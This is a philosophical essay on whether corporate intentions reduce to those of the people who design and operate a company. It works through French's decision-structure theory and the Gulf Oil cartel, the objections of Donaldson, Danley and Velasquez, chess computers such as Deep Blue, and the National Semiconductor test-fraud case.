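# Whose intentions are a corporation's? Reducing structure-based corporate intentions to those of designers and operators

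## The question, and the theory of corporate intention that raised it

Philosophers of action and business ethicists who study corporate intention ask what makes a sentence such as "the company meant to mislead its customers" true, when it is true. People say such things every day, and courts act on them, although a company has no brain and mostly acts only when someone who works for it does. Some philosophers hold that such sentences can be literally true, because the way a company reaches its decisions gives it aims and reasons of its own. Reductionists reply that any intention belongs to people, either those who set up the company's rules or those who act under them.

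Much of the modern debate goes back to the American philosopher Peter French, who published "The Corporation as a Moral Person" in 1979 and expanded on it in a 1984 book, *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*. French argued that corporations can be "full-fledged moral persons" that have rights and duties, can be blamed, and have the same moral standing as human beings. The argument depends on intention, because French held that anything that can act intentionally can be held responsible for what it does. He located a company's intentions in its corporate internal decision structure, or CID structure, which consists of the organization chart and the rules that determine when a decision counts as the company's.

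### Three votes at Gulf Oil

French started from a column by Tom Wicker of the *New York Times*. Gulf Oil had run an advertisement blaming the energy crisis on society as a whole, and Wicker, annoyed, put the blame back on Gulf. French wanted to show that a complaint like Wicker's makes sense without being translated into a complaint about particular people at Gulf.

In French's example, three executives, X, Y and Z, have to decide whether Gulf Oil will join a world uranium cartel. The lower ranks have sent them many factual reports, contingency plans, financial estimates and legal opinions. Many people have worked on these papers, so any private motive a junior manager had for slanting a report has less influence by the time the executives read it. All three vote yes, though French adds that X may have taken a bribe.

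A uranium cartel did exist in the 1970s, and Gulf's Canadian subsidiary belonged to it. Time's *The Uranium Cartel's Fallout* reported that the lawsuits that followed raised the question of whether Gulf had joined willingly or, as it claimed, been forced to by the Canadian government. So lawyers were already arguing over something like the will of Gulf Oil. French's version leaves out the Canadian government, so Gulf decides freely and only the philosophical puzzle remains.

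### The chart and the rules

The organization chart shows who holds which post, who reports to whom, and at what level each kind of decision belongs. French called it the grammar of corporate decision-making. But the chart cannot show whether three executives have made a decision for Gulf or merely agreed informally among themselves. A company needs what French called recognition rules to determine that. He took the term from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it for the tests by which officials identify what is law.

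French's recognition rules are of two kinds. Rules of procedure specify which posts make a decision together and who higher up must ratify it. Rules of policy require the decision to fit the company's standing aims and beliefs, which an outsider can gather from its charter, annual reports and past conduct.

Axeman (1990), in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, a dissertation largely about French, objects that French relies too heavily on Hart's idea, because Hart's rules determine whether a decision is legitimate and Hart's discussion of them has nothing to do with intention. The objection is right about procedure, since the rules of an election determine who won without showing that the electorate has a mind. French's case has to rest on policy, because only policy supplies anything for the company to want or believe.

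A thought experiment in Strudler's *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (2023) reveals a different weakness. Strudler imagines drawing up an organization chart with places for Strudler, the reader and Boris Johnson, adding a policy that permits Strudler to commit a crime, and then painting graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. The act conforms to the chart and the policy, yet it would be absurd to say that the three-member organization did it. A CID structure has no effect unless people accept it as binding on them. French says little about what this acceptance consists in, and a reductionist will examine it first.

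### One event, two descriptions

French turned to the theory of action of Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, to get from a valid decision to an intention. Ferrero's *Intention* describes Davidson's early account, on which people act intentionally when a desire and a belief together cause what they do. For example, somebody comes home at dusk, wants the room lit, believes that the switch will light it, and flips the switch. Outside, a prowler sees the light and learns that someone is in. Davidson counts this as a single action, the movement of a finger, which can be truly described as flipping the switch, lighting the room, or alerting the prowler. The action is intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third, because the person's desire and belief did not involve a prowler.

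An action is intentional under some descriptions and unintentional under others, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is intentional without specifying a description. Replacing one true description with another can turn a true statement about intention into a false one. Davidson based his test of agency on this point, holding that someone is the agent of an event if there is at least one description of what they did under which they did it intentionally.

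French applies the test to the vote at Gulf in four steps.

1. X votes yes, Y votes yes and Z votes yes, each for whatever reason.
2. Under Gulf's rules of procedure, when the holders of these three posts vote unanimously, the company has decided. The event therefore has another true description: Gulf Oil decided to join the cartel.
3. Gulf's policies contain a desire, for higher profits, and a belief, that less competition will bring them. Joining the cartel fits both.
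4. The event therefore has a still fuller description: Gulf Oil decided to join the cartel in order to raise its profits. Under this description the act is intentional, and Gulf is its agent.

For French, procedure makes the vote the company's act, and only its fit with policy makes that act intentional. He therefore does not claim to have found an intention at step 2. Strudler quotes a later statement in which French says that an act that implements policy and follows procedure is "done for corporate reasons or for corporate purposes".

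The bribe explains why X voted yes, but on French's view it does not explain why Gulf joined the cartel, because Gulf's reason comes from its policy, which is the same whether or not X is honest. Gulf's reason would also be the same if Y had voted out of spite and Z for no reason at all. "X voted yes for the money" and "Gulf joined for the profits" describe one event, but a reason for it under one description need not be a reason for it under the other, just as wanting a lit room is a reason for turning on the light but not for alerting the prowler.

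This is ingenious, but it differs from Davidson's example, where every description has the same subject, since whoever flips the switch also alerts the prowler. French's subject changes from three people to a company between the first step and the second. Axeman objects that Davidson discusses only human agents. That seems true, but it hardly settles whether the theory could cover others.

The requirement about causes is harder to deal with. For Davidson, a person may have several reasons that would justify an act, but the one they acted on is the one that caused it. Suppose that all three executives took bribes. Gulf's policy still fits the decision, but it is unclear whether the policy caused anything. French has a partial answer in the mountain of papers. The cartel came up for a vote because people lower down, following policy, had worked out that it would be profitable, so policy is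 ordinarily one of the causes. This answer fails if the person who paid the bribes also got the item onto the agenda. The profit motive then looks like a respectable justification that no one acted on.

Ouyang and Shiner (1995), in *Organizations and Agency*, defend French against a different complaint. Several critics say that a company cannot intend anything because it has no mind. Ouyang and Shiner reply that these critics take "intend" in its full human sense, while French, as they read him, meant something much less demanding. A sentence that ascribes an intention to a company is true when certain conditions hold, and decision structures and policies are a plausible place to look for those conditions. An organization can be an agent in this sense, which Ouyang and Shiner call weak because it covers far more cases than plain intentional action. They compare this difference to the one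 in criminal law between general intent (roughly, meaning to do the act) and specific intent (meaning to bring about some further result).

This weakness causes two problems. Ouyang and Shiner observe that French's text presents this kind of agency as necessary for being a moral person, while his argument requires it to be sufficient. The weakness also leaves room for reduction. If "Gulf intentionally joined the cartel" is true whenever a vote satisfies some rules, a reductionist can accept the sentence and add that people wrote the rules, accept them, and cast the votes.

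### Whose intention, and of what kind

A reductionist can point to two groups, designers and operators. A designer writes or sets up a structure, like a parent who draws up the family's washing-up rota. An operator acts within the structure or runs it, like the child whose turn it is on Tuesday. At Gulf, the designers are the founders and directors who established the posts and policies, and X, Y and Z are operators. One person can be both, which is usual in a young company.

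These people can also intend different things. Suppose Ben and a friend toss a coin to settle who pays for dinner. Each intends that the loser pay. This is a procedural intention, an intention that a procedure be followed whatever its result. Neither intends that Ben pay, even if Ben loses. A friend who insists on paying because it is Ben's birthday has a specific intention, an intention that a particular result come about.

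Some results don't clearly fit either description. Ferrero imagines an electrician who flips a switch only to test the circuit, knows that the room will light up, and does not care whether it does. Davidson's account does not explicitly settle whether the electrician lights the room intentionally. Companies likewise produce many foreseen effects that nobody wanted.

Procedural intentions may also be what Strudler's sham chart lacks. Strudler goes on to discuss the philosopher Michael Bratman. On Bratman's theory, the people at the core of an organization share a policy that the group conform to its rules, while everyone else at least intends to conform, whether or not they like the rules. Both attitudes are about a procedure rather than any particular outcome. They give the reductionist much more to appeal to, because a result that no one aimed at may still come from a procedure that someone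 meant people to follow. The coin toss suggests that this isn't enough to make the result intended, or at least that calling it "intended" stretches the word.

The vote at Gulf cannot settle whether a corporation's intentions reduce to those of its designers and operators. X, Y and Z each specifically intended Gulf to join the cartel, and their intentions fully explain the result. French can attribute only the reason for joining to the company itself, and a reductionist will say that this reason belongs to whoever wrote the policy.

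The last terms concern what it is to have an intention at all. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way a belief, a wish or a sentence is about something, and intentions in the everyday sense are one variety of it. Intrinsic intentionality is a mind's own capacity to have beliefs, aims and intentions. A thirsty person's wish for water, for example, is about water without anyone having given it that meaning. The word "milk" on a shopping list has derived intentionality, since it is about milk only because people use the word that way. When a driver says that the car doesn't want to start on cold mornings, the intentionality is merely as-if, because the driver is talking as though the car had wishes when it has none.

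The distinctions come from the American philosopher John Searle. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle treats the meaning of language as derived from the "more biologically basic" intentionality of minds and brains. Jafarov (2019) discusses the threefold division and Daniel Dennett's criticism of it. Dennett denied that human minds have any special underived intentionality. If he is right, the executives' intentions are no more intrinsic than the company's, and reductionists lose the contrast they usually rely on.

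Everyone can agree that a written policy such as "increase the return to shareholders" has derived intentionality, as the shopping list does. The dispute is whether the company that follows the policy has more than derived intentionality. French has to say that it does, because he insisted that Wicker's complaint needs no paraphrase.

### Four claims that go by the name of reduction

Critics of French often make several claims at once, and evidence for one of them then passes for evidence for the rest. At least four are worth keeping apart:

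- The causal claim: people cause every corporate act.
- The design claim: the structure's aims are its designers' aims.
- The no-intention claim: the structure has no intentions in the literal sense.
- The blame claim: only people deserve blame for what a company does.

French accepts the causal claim and rejects the other three. He says a company can pursue its goals only by setting the people in its various posts to work. Strudler uses the notion of supervenience to explain why this position is consistent: one set of properties can depend on another without being identical to it. A tomato cannot change color unless its molecules change, yet we can distinguish the color from the molecules. Christian List and Philip Pettit think that a group agent depends on its members in the same way, and Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are agents and are fit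 to be held responsible for their actions. French and Pettit therefore both accept that only human beings voted at Gulf.

The design claim is about the content of a corporation's aims. It holds that every aim the structure has is one that some designer had. Thomas Donaldson and John Danley pressed objections of this kind against French early on. French had an answer in 1979. He argued that the founders of a company usually want different things, and that their bargaining produces a long-range point of view that none of them held beforehand. This point of view then stays fairly stable while directors come and go. But even if French is wrong, and every aim Gulf has is one that a founder had before it, it would not follow that Gulf has no intentions. A daughter may take all her ambitions from her parents, but they are still her own, and she acts on them and can be blamed for them. Someone could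 say the same of Gulf and its founders.

Nor does the design claim depend on the causal one. If a shop's ordering program buys stock at three in the morning with nobody in the building, it may serve the owner's aims perfectly although no person does anything at the time. (One can insist that the owner caused the purchase by installing the program. In so loose a sense of "cause" the causal claim is nearly impossible to deny, and correspondingly uninteresting.)

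Someone who holds only the no-intention claim has to think that a structure can produce results that match nobody's aims and that the structure did not intend either. A traffic jam is an example, since it has no intentions and the drivers in it were all trying to do something else. One can also deny that a company has intentions and still hold it responsible. Axeman describes a group of writers, Kenneth Goodpaster, John Matthews and Christopher Stone, who ask companies to meet moral standards modelled on those for individuals and leave aside whether companies have intentions. Ouyang and Shiner mention others who use French's decision structures to argue for corporate responsibility but drop the part that comes from Davidson. The no-intention claim still has opponents who go at least as far as French did. Morrison and Mota, for example, write of a "corporate mind", a set of long-lived beliefs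 and intentions that drives what an organization does.

A company might have intentions without being to blame for acting on them. A dog that takes a sausage from a picnic surely wants the sausage and means to get it, but the person to blame is the owner who let the dog loose. French thought that a company can itself be to blame. French's 1984 book distinguishes aggregates, such as crowds, from what it calls conglomerates, such as General Motors, which stay the same while their members change. On French's view, blaming a conglomerate is not the same as blaming each of its members, and the blame does not automatically pass to any of them. Garrett (1989) is willing to grant that companies have intentions and act on them, but doubts that any of the blame has to stay with the company.

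Strudler reaches the blame claim by a different argument. He accepts that some groups have intentions but denies that a very large company, as a whole, is one of them when it does wrong. At Volkswagen, engineers and managers fitted diesel cars with devices that made them look cleaner in emissions tests than they were on the road. They may well have formed a group with an intention of its own. The workers who installed the seats and windshields had no part in the scheme and did not know about it. Strudler sees no more reason to include them in that group than to say that the crew of a hijacked ship, scrubbing the deck while three pirates turn the wheel, helped to steer it south.

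## A chess computer: the argument that a structure carries its designers' aims

People created Gulf Oil's CID structure, including its organizational chart and its aim of higher profits. Two of French's early critics, Thomas Donaldson and John Danley, thought this seriously weakened his theory. If people put the aims into the structure, the structure is evidence of what those people intended, much as a will is evidence of what its author wanted done with the house.

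### Donaldson's objection

The business ethicist Donaldson made his objection in *Corporations and Morality* (1982). He accepts that companies may deliberate and decide for reasons of policy, but doubts that this reveals any intention of the company's own. In Axeman's summary, Donaldson holds that the CID structure mostly reveals the intentions of founders, directors, stockholders and so on.

The people on this list may have intended different sorts of things. A founder may have written the policy on profits, and a director may have voted to apply it to uranium. Someone who held a hundred Gulf shares through a broker probably wanted the shares to go up, and may not have known that Gulf was involved in uranium. So the list explains fairly well where Gulf's aim of making money came from, but leaves it much less clear who intended the cartel. The phrase "for the most part" also allows that some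 part of the corporation's intentions may not come from these people.

Donaldson also argues that having intentions would not be enough to make a company a moral agent, and he cites lower animals and computers as evidence. He seems to accept that a computer can have intentions of some kind, so the argument supports the blame claim but not the design claim.

Donaldson goes on to propose two conditions that a company would have to meet to be a special, non-human kind of moral agent. It must be able to use moral reasons in making decisions, and its decision process must be able to control its own policies and rules as well as its outward acts. The second condition is in tension with his objection, because a company that can rewrite its policies will, after a few decades, have policies that its founders never saw. Donaldson could reply that the structure now shows the intentions of whoever revised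 it last. That reply works if the revisers intended what their revisions led to, but people who amend one rule among many often don't know how it will interact with the rest.

### Danley's charge of equivocation

Danley's *Corporate Moral Agency: The Case for Anthropological Bigotry* (1980) argues that corporations cannot intend anything and that only persons, meaning entities with particular physical and mental properties, can be morally responsible. According to Danley, French reaches the opposite conclusion by changing the meaning of "intend" while claiming to use the word as everyone else does. If the word is stretched to cover corporations, it could also cover plants, animals and machines, and Danley uses a chess computer as the example of a machine.

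The charge is easier to assess with French's argument written out:

1. Whatever intends its acts can be held responsible for them.
2. Gulf Oil intended to join the cartel.
3. So Gulf Oil can be held responsible for joining it.

Line 1 is plausible because it makes us think of people, who can plan something out of malice and regret it afterwards. In line 2, "intended" means only that a valid decision fitted the company's policy. If the word has this thin meaning in both lines, line 1 implies that a chess computer is answerable for taking a bishop. If it has the full human meaning in both, French has not shown that line 2 is true. Ouyang and Shiner's defence, that French always meant something undemanding by "intend", supports line 2 but makes line 1 implausible.

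Danley seems to be right about this. But the charge of equivocation only blocks the inference from intention to responsibility. It leaves open whether the thin sort of intention belongs to the company or to the people who designed it. Danley argues separately that "the corporation is more like a machine than an organism", because human beings invent, design, modify and operate it. Many machines are "controlled by the few for the benefit of the few", and he thinks companies are too. He concludes that our concern should be with the designers and operators. He worries that on French's view there could be crimes without criminals, and moral outrage could be directed only at a fictional being.

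It matters that Danley includes operators. He also complains that real companies often do not make decisions the way their charts lay down. If someone redrew the chart to match what people actually do, it could no longer be used to tell the company's acts from everyone else's. And if the charter defined what counts as a corporate act, no company could ever act illegally. These are problems for French, but the gap between chart and practice is also a problem for any critic who relies on designers alone, because the intentions of whoever drew the chart are a poor guide to practice that has drifted away from it.

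### Who intended the winning move?

A traditional chess program works by search. It lists the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores each final position with a formula that the programmers wrote. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will always take its best option, and plays the move with the highest score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, could analyze more than 200 million moves a second, according to *The Human Checkmate* in The New Atlantis.

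The programmers intended Deep Blue to win and to play whatever move its calculations favoured. The second is a procedural intention. They had no specific intention about most of the moves, because they did not know what the moves would be. Nobody on the team played as well as Kasparov, so they would probably have picked worse moves themselves.

As with the prowler and the light switch, whether someone intended an event can depend on how it is described. The programmers intended the computer to play the highest-scoring move. Suppose that move is rook takes pawn. It does not follow that they intended the computer to take the pawn, even though taking the pawn and playing the highest-scoring move are the same event.

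A programmer may specifically intend other moves in the same game. Chess programs usually start from an opening book, a stored list of moves that people have chosen in advance. If a programmer enters a reply because it will annoy a particular opponent, the programmer intends that specific reply, and the computer merely delivers it. In *Higher Games*, an MIT Technology Review article about the match, Dennett grants that the designers had done much of Deep Blue's analytical work for it. But he points out that Kasparov had also benefited from an enormous amount of exploration by other players and coaches, and from books. We do not usually conclude from such help that Kasparov's coaches made his moves.

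Prospect's *The Next Move* was much more dismissive of Deep Blue, and compared crediting it with brilliance to crediting a storm cloud or a chainsaw. The person holding a chainsaw chooses which tree to cut, so somebody specifically intends that tree to fall. But a storm cloud has no designer or operator, and nobody intends what it does. Deep Blue's designers wanted it to win but mostly left the moves to the calculation, so neither comparison fits it very well.

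### A habit that no one wrote down

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) uses a chess computer to explain when it is reasonable to talk about a thing's beliefs and desires. It describes three ways to predict the computer's moves. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to its circuits. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, one asks what move would be most rational given the goals of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already "too complex for even their own designers" to predict from the program, so anyone who hoped to beat them had to treat them rather like a human opponent.

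Dennett defines an intentional system as a thing whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has any. He calls the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", and he says that the method works whatever the thing's origin and whether or not it is a moral agent. French could have used this account to defend the thin sense of "intend", but it doesn't help him show that corporations can be blamed.

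A better-known example comes from *Brainstorms* (1981), a collection of Dennett's essays. The designer of one chess program criticizes a rival's program for wanting to get its queen out early. This is useful to know because an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contains no instruction like "get the queen out early", and the tendency comes from other instructions working together.

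A scoring formula might count the pieces and add a tenth of a pawn for each square that a piece can move to, because active pieces are generally good. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to four squares. From h5, it could move to thirteen, which would add nine-tenths of a pawn to White's score. Bringing out the king's knight instead, as most teachers recommend, gives the knight two more squares but the queen three fewer. A program that does not look far ahead will therefore tend to bring the queen out, although its programmer may never have thought about queens in particular.

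Getting the queen out early isn't the programmer's aim. The programmer wanted active pieces and would probably be embarrassed by the habit. A defender of Donaldson can say that it is nobody's aim. On this view the habit is a side effect, and calling it something the program wants is only a handy way of predicting it. That position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that a designer put in every aim we find in a structure. The defender now needs a separate argument for the no-intention claim, that some of what looks like an aim isn't one.

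The answer may also change over time. Once the programmer has heard the criticism and released the next version without fixing the problem, the programmer foresees and tolerates the program's early queen moves. The moves then resemble the light that Ferrero's electrician knows will come on, and are harder to treat as an accident.

### Borrowed aims

Searle's account of derived intentionality is the most natural support for the no-intention claim. On his view, an artefact gets its aims from the people who make or use it. The signals inside a chess computer are about rooks and pawns only because people treat them that way. Manuel Velasquez, another critic of French, later placed a company's intentions in Searle's as-if category.

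Searle's best-known argument that programs don't understand anything is the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers convince people outside that they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but the person inside is only matching shapes. Since a computer running a program does nothing more than this, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The same would go for chess, since someone could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and win without knowing that it was a game.

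Dennett answers that the person is only one part of the system, and we should not expect a part to understand what the whole does. No single brain cell understands Chinese either. French needs a similar claim about Gulf, because he wants the company to have a reason that need not be X's, Y's or Z's. Many people find it hard to believe that a person and a rule book together understand Chinese when the person doesn't, and Dennett's reply does little to persuade them. But it does show that the person's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that the system fails to understand it.

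Dennett has a different argument against the idea that a structure's aims are borrowed from its designers. In 1971 he imagined finding strange creatures on a distant planet. If natural selection had shaped them, we could work out what they needed, ascribe suitable beliefs and desires to them, and predict their behavior. We would be treating them just as we treat the chess computer. He later applied the point to human beings. Suppose someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century designs a robot to keep them safe until then, and goes into cold storage inside it. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for centuries with nobody awake to instruct it. Dennett argues that if its aims are borrowed from the sleeper, then ours are borrowed too, because natural selection shaped our bodies to preserve and pass on our genes, much as the sleeper designed the robot to preserve its passenger.

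Searle has a good reply. Derived intentionality comes from someone with a mind, and human intentionality had no such source. Genes don't want anything and natural selection has no purposes, so when we say that selection "designed" the eye to see, we are speaking as if it had aims.

Dennett's best answer is to accept that selection has no mind and argue that a process without aims has therefore produced creatures that have them. So a thing can have aims that were not in whatever made it, and its history cannot settle whether its aims are its own. Searle can agree with much of this. He thinks brains produce intentionality because of what they do, whatever their history, and he allows that an artefact with the same causal powers would have it too. He denies only that running a program is enough to supply those powers.

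The two therefore agree more about origins than they seem to, and this weakens the designer objection. The fact that people designed a structure does not by itself show that it has no aims of its own. A reductionist must add that the structure lacks whatever gives human beings their aims. *Machine Intentions* describes the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's attempt to say what this is. She argues that an original agent must be able to form intentions, and that this requires a first-person perspective that cannot be reduced to anything else. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective, she says, so they cannot be original agents. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that machines necessarily lack this perspective, which is also the claim Dennett would be least likely to accept.

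A company would probably fail Baker's test too, but it is an unusual machine because its working parts are people. The person in the Chinese room does not understand the questions, whereas X, Y and Z knew what a cartel was. Danley's comparison misses this difference because it places people outside the machine, as its designers and operators, when in a company they are also its parts. A reductionist therefore has many more minds to appeal to in a company than in the case of Deep Blue, where there are only the programmers.

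Courts may be able to avoid much of this dispute. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has never simply described inner states, and that courts infer or impute it to allocate blame and manage risk. Judges in cases about trading programs have still asked what the programmers knew. If Gervais and Nay are right, a court could attribute an intention to a company without deciding between Searle and Dennett, but it would still need a reason to attribute that intention to the company rather than to a programmer or a manager.

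### Purposes and single moves

The designer objection is strongest when it concerns the purpose of a whole structure. We find out what a chess program is for by asking the people who wrote it or use it, and the same is broadly true of a company's founding policies. Donaldson has since given purpose a larger role, arguing in *Androids and Corporations* (2019) that a corporation's purpose constrains which moral rights we can assign to it. He thinks it is a mistake to deny something a right merely because it is not a human person, and equally a mistake to treat a corporation as a black box that can be given any moral property we like.

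But a purpose rarely determines a single output. In the middle of a chess game there may be thirty or forty legal moves, and the aim of winning does not determine which one to play. The aim of raising profits could have led Gulf to join the cartel or to stay outside and undercut it. The founders very likely had no view about uranium at all. Knowing what they wanted is not enough to establish whether they intended the cartel; one also has to find out whether anybody chose this particular result, or at least foresaw it.

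Another reason not to rely too heavily on the chess computer is that in a company, somebody usually sees a decision before it is carried out and can stop it. Once a game was under way, nobody at IBM was supposed to replace Deep Blue's next move with a better one, whereas X, Y and Z could read the papers on the uranium cartel, see what the company was about to do, and vote against it.

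## Faked chip tests at National Semiconductor: Velasquez's argument that only members intend

National Semiconductor, a chip maker in Santa Clara, California, sold computer chips to the US Defense Department with false records of tests that the chips should have gone through. It pleaded guilty in March 1984. Manuel Velasquez, the critic of French who put corporate intentions in Searle's as-if category, tells the story in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003). He teaches business ethics at Santa Clara University. By his account, more than a hundred employees knew about the falsified records. Most of them let it happen, but workers in Singapore refused to go along. The Defense Department thought the company's guilty plea was not enough and demanded punishment for the individuals involved.

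To fake a test record, someone has to write down a result knowing that no test produced it. Deep Blue's programmers did not know most of the moves their program would play, but the people who faked these records specifically intended them to show tests that had not taken place. They may have had different reasons, such as shipping on time or keeping a job.

The refusal in Singapore matters to Velasquez as much as the fraud does. A company's instructions have no effect until somebody acts on them, and these workers refused to, whereas Deep Blue could not decline to play the move with the highest score. But the fraud went ahead without them. The employees together controlled whether it happened, but most had little control individually, and many of those who took part could probably have said, truthfully, that somebody else would have filled in the form.

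### One mind and one body

Velasquez had published his main argument before the guilty plea, in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983). It turns on where an act originates:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an act only if the act originates in that agent. The agent must have formed the plan to bring it about, possibly with help from others, and must have carried out the plan through bodily movements under the agent's direct control.
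2. A company has no mind in which to form a plan and no body that it directly controls.
3. So a company's acts do not originate in the company. They originate in the members who planned them and carried them out.
4. So those members are morally responsible for the acts, and the company is not.

The argument sets aside acts that come about through negligence or omission.

Velasquez uses "direct control" to mean the control people have over their own bodies. An employee could record a false result simply by writing it down, but a manager had to get somebody else to write it. That person could refuse on principle, as the workers in Singapore did. Axeman explains that the two conditions correspond to the guilty mind and the guilty act that criminal law looks for, and Velasquez insists that both belong to the same agent. French's account of Gulf separates them by attributing the intention to raise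 profits to Gulf and the votes to X, Y and Z.

The demand for direct control may seem too strict. Someone who hires a killer doesn't control whether the killer shoots, yet we blame the client for the murder. Velasquez can answer that the client directly controlled the making of the deal, which brought about the death, and he can say the same of managers who give orders. But this answer concedes that an act can originate in someone who relies on other people's free choices to complete it, and French may ask why a company can't rely on its employees in the same way. The remaining difference is that the client made some first movement and the company made none. This seems minor, since we blame the client mainly for wanting and planning the death. French and Velasquez originally disagreed about whether a company can want and plan things.

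Velasquez accepts that companies act, and reduces only their intentions and blame to those of their members. Goto's *Corporate Moral Agency*, a Japanese study of his dispute with French, points to a note in the 1983 paper where Velasquez rejects a complete reduction of a company's acts to its members' acts. A clerk's entry on a form counts as National Semiconductor's certifying a chip only because the clerk holds a certain post, the post stands in certain relations to others, and such an entry counts as the company's under social rules. French could agree with nearly all of this.

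The posts and rules also help with a weakness in Velasquez's account of ordinary speech. According to Axeman, Velasquez thinks that outsiders blame "the company" because they don't know which members were responsible, so the phrase is shorthand for some members who did the thing on purpose. This reading is too loose. If a dozen employees had stolen good chips from the warehouse and left duds in the boxes, some members would have cheated the Pentagon on purpose, but we would say that they had cheated the company too. The false records are the company's doing because people produced them as part of their jobs. Velasquez can add this condition to his reading without giving the company an intention of its own.

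He also worries that when the company takes the blame, the wrongdoers escape it. The Defense Department evidently had the same worry. His other argument about punishment, from the 1983 paper, is weaker. He argues that nobody can punish a company without punishing its members, some of whom may be innocent, and he calls the opposing view a "dangerous organicism". But harming people in the course of a punishment is not the same as punishing them. Children suffer when a judge sends their parent to prison, for example, but no one thinks the judge is punishing the children.

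### The people who act and the people who write the rules

Velasquez and Danley both hold that the blame belongs to human beings, but Danley blames designers and operators alike, while Velasquez mainly blames operators. In a passage that Axeman quotes, Velasquez describes policies and procedures as "wholly the products of the intentional actions of other agents", and adds that they take effect only when people freely choose to follow them. He mentions designers in this 1983 argument to show that a policy cannot start anything by itself. He blames the people "who knowingly and intentionally bring about the corporation's acts", and someone can write a policy without being one of them.

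One of the newspaper reports on National Semiconductor that Velasquez lists, from the *San Jose Mercury News* in June 1984, is headlined "The 91 Steps to a Fail-safe Chip". Whoever laid down those steps presumably wanted chips that worked. Donaldson suggests that a structure mostly reveals the intentions of founders, directors and the like, and this may well be true of the testing procedures. But the fraud consisted in not following those procedures, so we can't learn from them who intended it.

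The case is awkward for French for the same reason. On his early theory, an act is the company's intentional act only if it follows the rules of procedure and fits the company's policy. If National Semiconductor's policy was to test its chips honestly, the fraud meets neither condition, so the theory implies that the company did not intend the fraud to which it pleaded guilty. French could reply that the company also had an unwritten policy, say of shipping on time whatever happened, and that the fraud served it. But we could learn of such a policy only from what managers and workers did and tolerated, and they are the people Velasquez told us to look at.

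### Properties that no member has

In the 2003 paper, Velasquez examines an argument he finds at the core of the case for treating a company as a separate moral agent. The argument is that a company has properties none of its members has, such as remaining the same company while its whole staff turns over, so it must be something distinct from them. Velasquez traces the mistake to the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a whole is true of each of its parts. If four people carry a piano downstairs together, none of them carried it alone, but it doesn't follow that some fifth thing carried it.

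Goto reports that the same paper draws a related distinction between real individual entities and collections of them. People, horses, frogs, plants and bacteria are real individual entities, which act in the world and have an existence of their own, while crowds, herds, groves and piles are only collections. Velasquez counts companies as collections, even if they have properties that their members lack.

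The piano example does not address survival, though. Four other people carrying the next piano would be a different group, whereas National Semiconductor with an entirely new staff would still be National Semiconductor. A herd is a better comparison, because it can outlast every cow in it without being an additional animal. So survival alone does not make something an agent. But French never relied on survival alone. He thought that companies are agents because they have a way of reaching decisions, which herds lack. Velasquez also needs to explain why a frog, which is made of many cells, counts as one individual while a company counts as many.

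Velasquez then defends two theses. The first is that individual members are always causally responsible for whatever a company does. A comparison with a wind-up toy makes this plausible. No spring or gear in the toy can walk, but together they make the toy walk. Similarly, when a company does something that no member does alone, the acts of particular members still bring it about. Goto adds that, for Velasquez, these members act on their own beliefs and desires about the company, not under the influence of some ghostly spirit of the organization.

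French accepted the causal claim from the start and never believed in a ghostly spirit, so this thesis does little to undermine his view. Goto also finds a gap in the thesis. Velasquez does not explain how the separate beliefs and desires of many people combine into one act of the company, or how the company's goals affect what its members want. French introduced the decision structure to explain both. More than a hundred people at National Semiconductor knew about the falsified records, yet the fraud continued, so something must have coordinated them. Orders, habit and the fear of losing a job are likely candidates, and all of them work through individual minds. Velasquez could therefore fill the gap without giving up the thesis.

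Causing a result is different from intending it. When many families bid for homes near a good school, they cause prices there to rise, but none of them wants that. If a newspaper then reports that the market is "trying to find its level", hardly anyone takes this literally. Velasquez's second thesis is that we should understand talk of a company's intentions in much the same way. In his summary, when we attribute intentions to corporations, we always attribute as-if intentionality, either descriptive or prescriptive.

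An ascription is descriptive when a thing behaves enough like something with a mind that mental words are useful. If a toy robot keeps moving its legs with an obstacle in front of it, we say that it thinks the way is clear. An ascription is prescriptive when people make it a rule that everyone must treat a thing as if it had a certain belief or aim. A child who announces "my soldier thinks yours is an enemy" is making a rule for the game, regardless of the soldier's actual properties.

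Velasquez compares such rules to what Searle calls institutional facts. Certain shells, for example, are money because a group of people agree to treat them as money. In Goto's account of the view, if a chief executive authorizes a committee to write a mission statement, the beliefs in the statement become the company's in the same way that the toy soldier acquires an enemy. Velasquez thinks holding a company responsible works like this too, and that French mistook a rule of this kind for a description.

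Goto reads Velasquez as treating everything we say about a company's intentions as prescriptive, although Velasquez's summary leaves room for both kinds of statement, as it must. Suppose National Semiconductor had issued a mission statement declaring its belief in honest testing. By the rules of the game, the company would then have believed in honest testing. But investigators who had seen the records would have said that it plainly did not, and they would have meant this as a report. We often discover that a company does not believe what it has declared, whereas a child cannot discover that a toy soldier secretly likes the enemy. So at least some statements about what a company believes or wants depend on evidence of how it behaves. French can then ask how much of the right behavior it would take to make such a statement literally true.

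As-if intentionality also differs from derived intentionality. The sentence "test every chip" in a manual has a meaning, which it derives from whoever wrote it. The robot has no belief that the way is clear, not even one derived from its manufacturer, who had no opinion about the obstacle. Velasquez puts a company's intentions in the same category as the robot's supposed belief. His second thesis therefore does not support the design claim, because it denies that the company has any literal aims, including any that its founders built into its structure.

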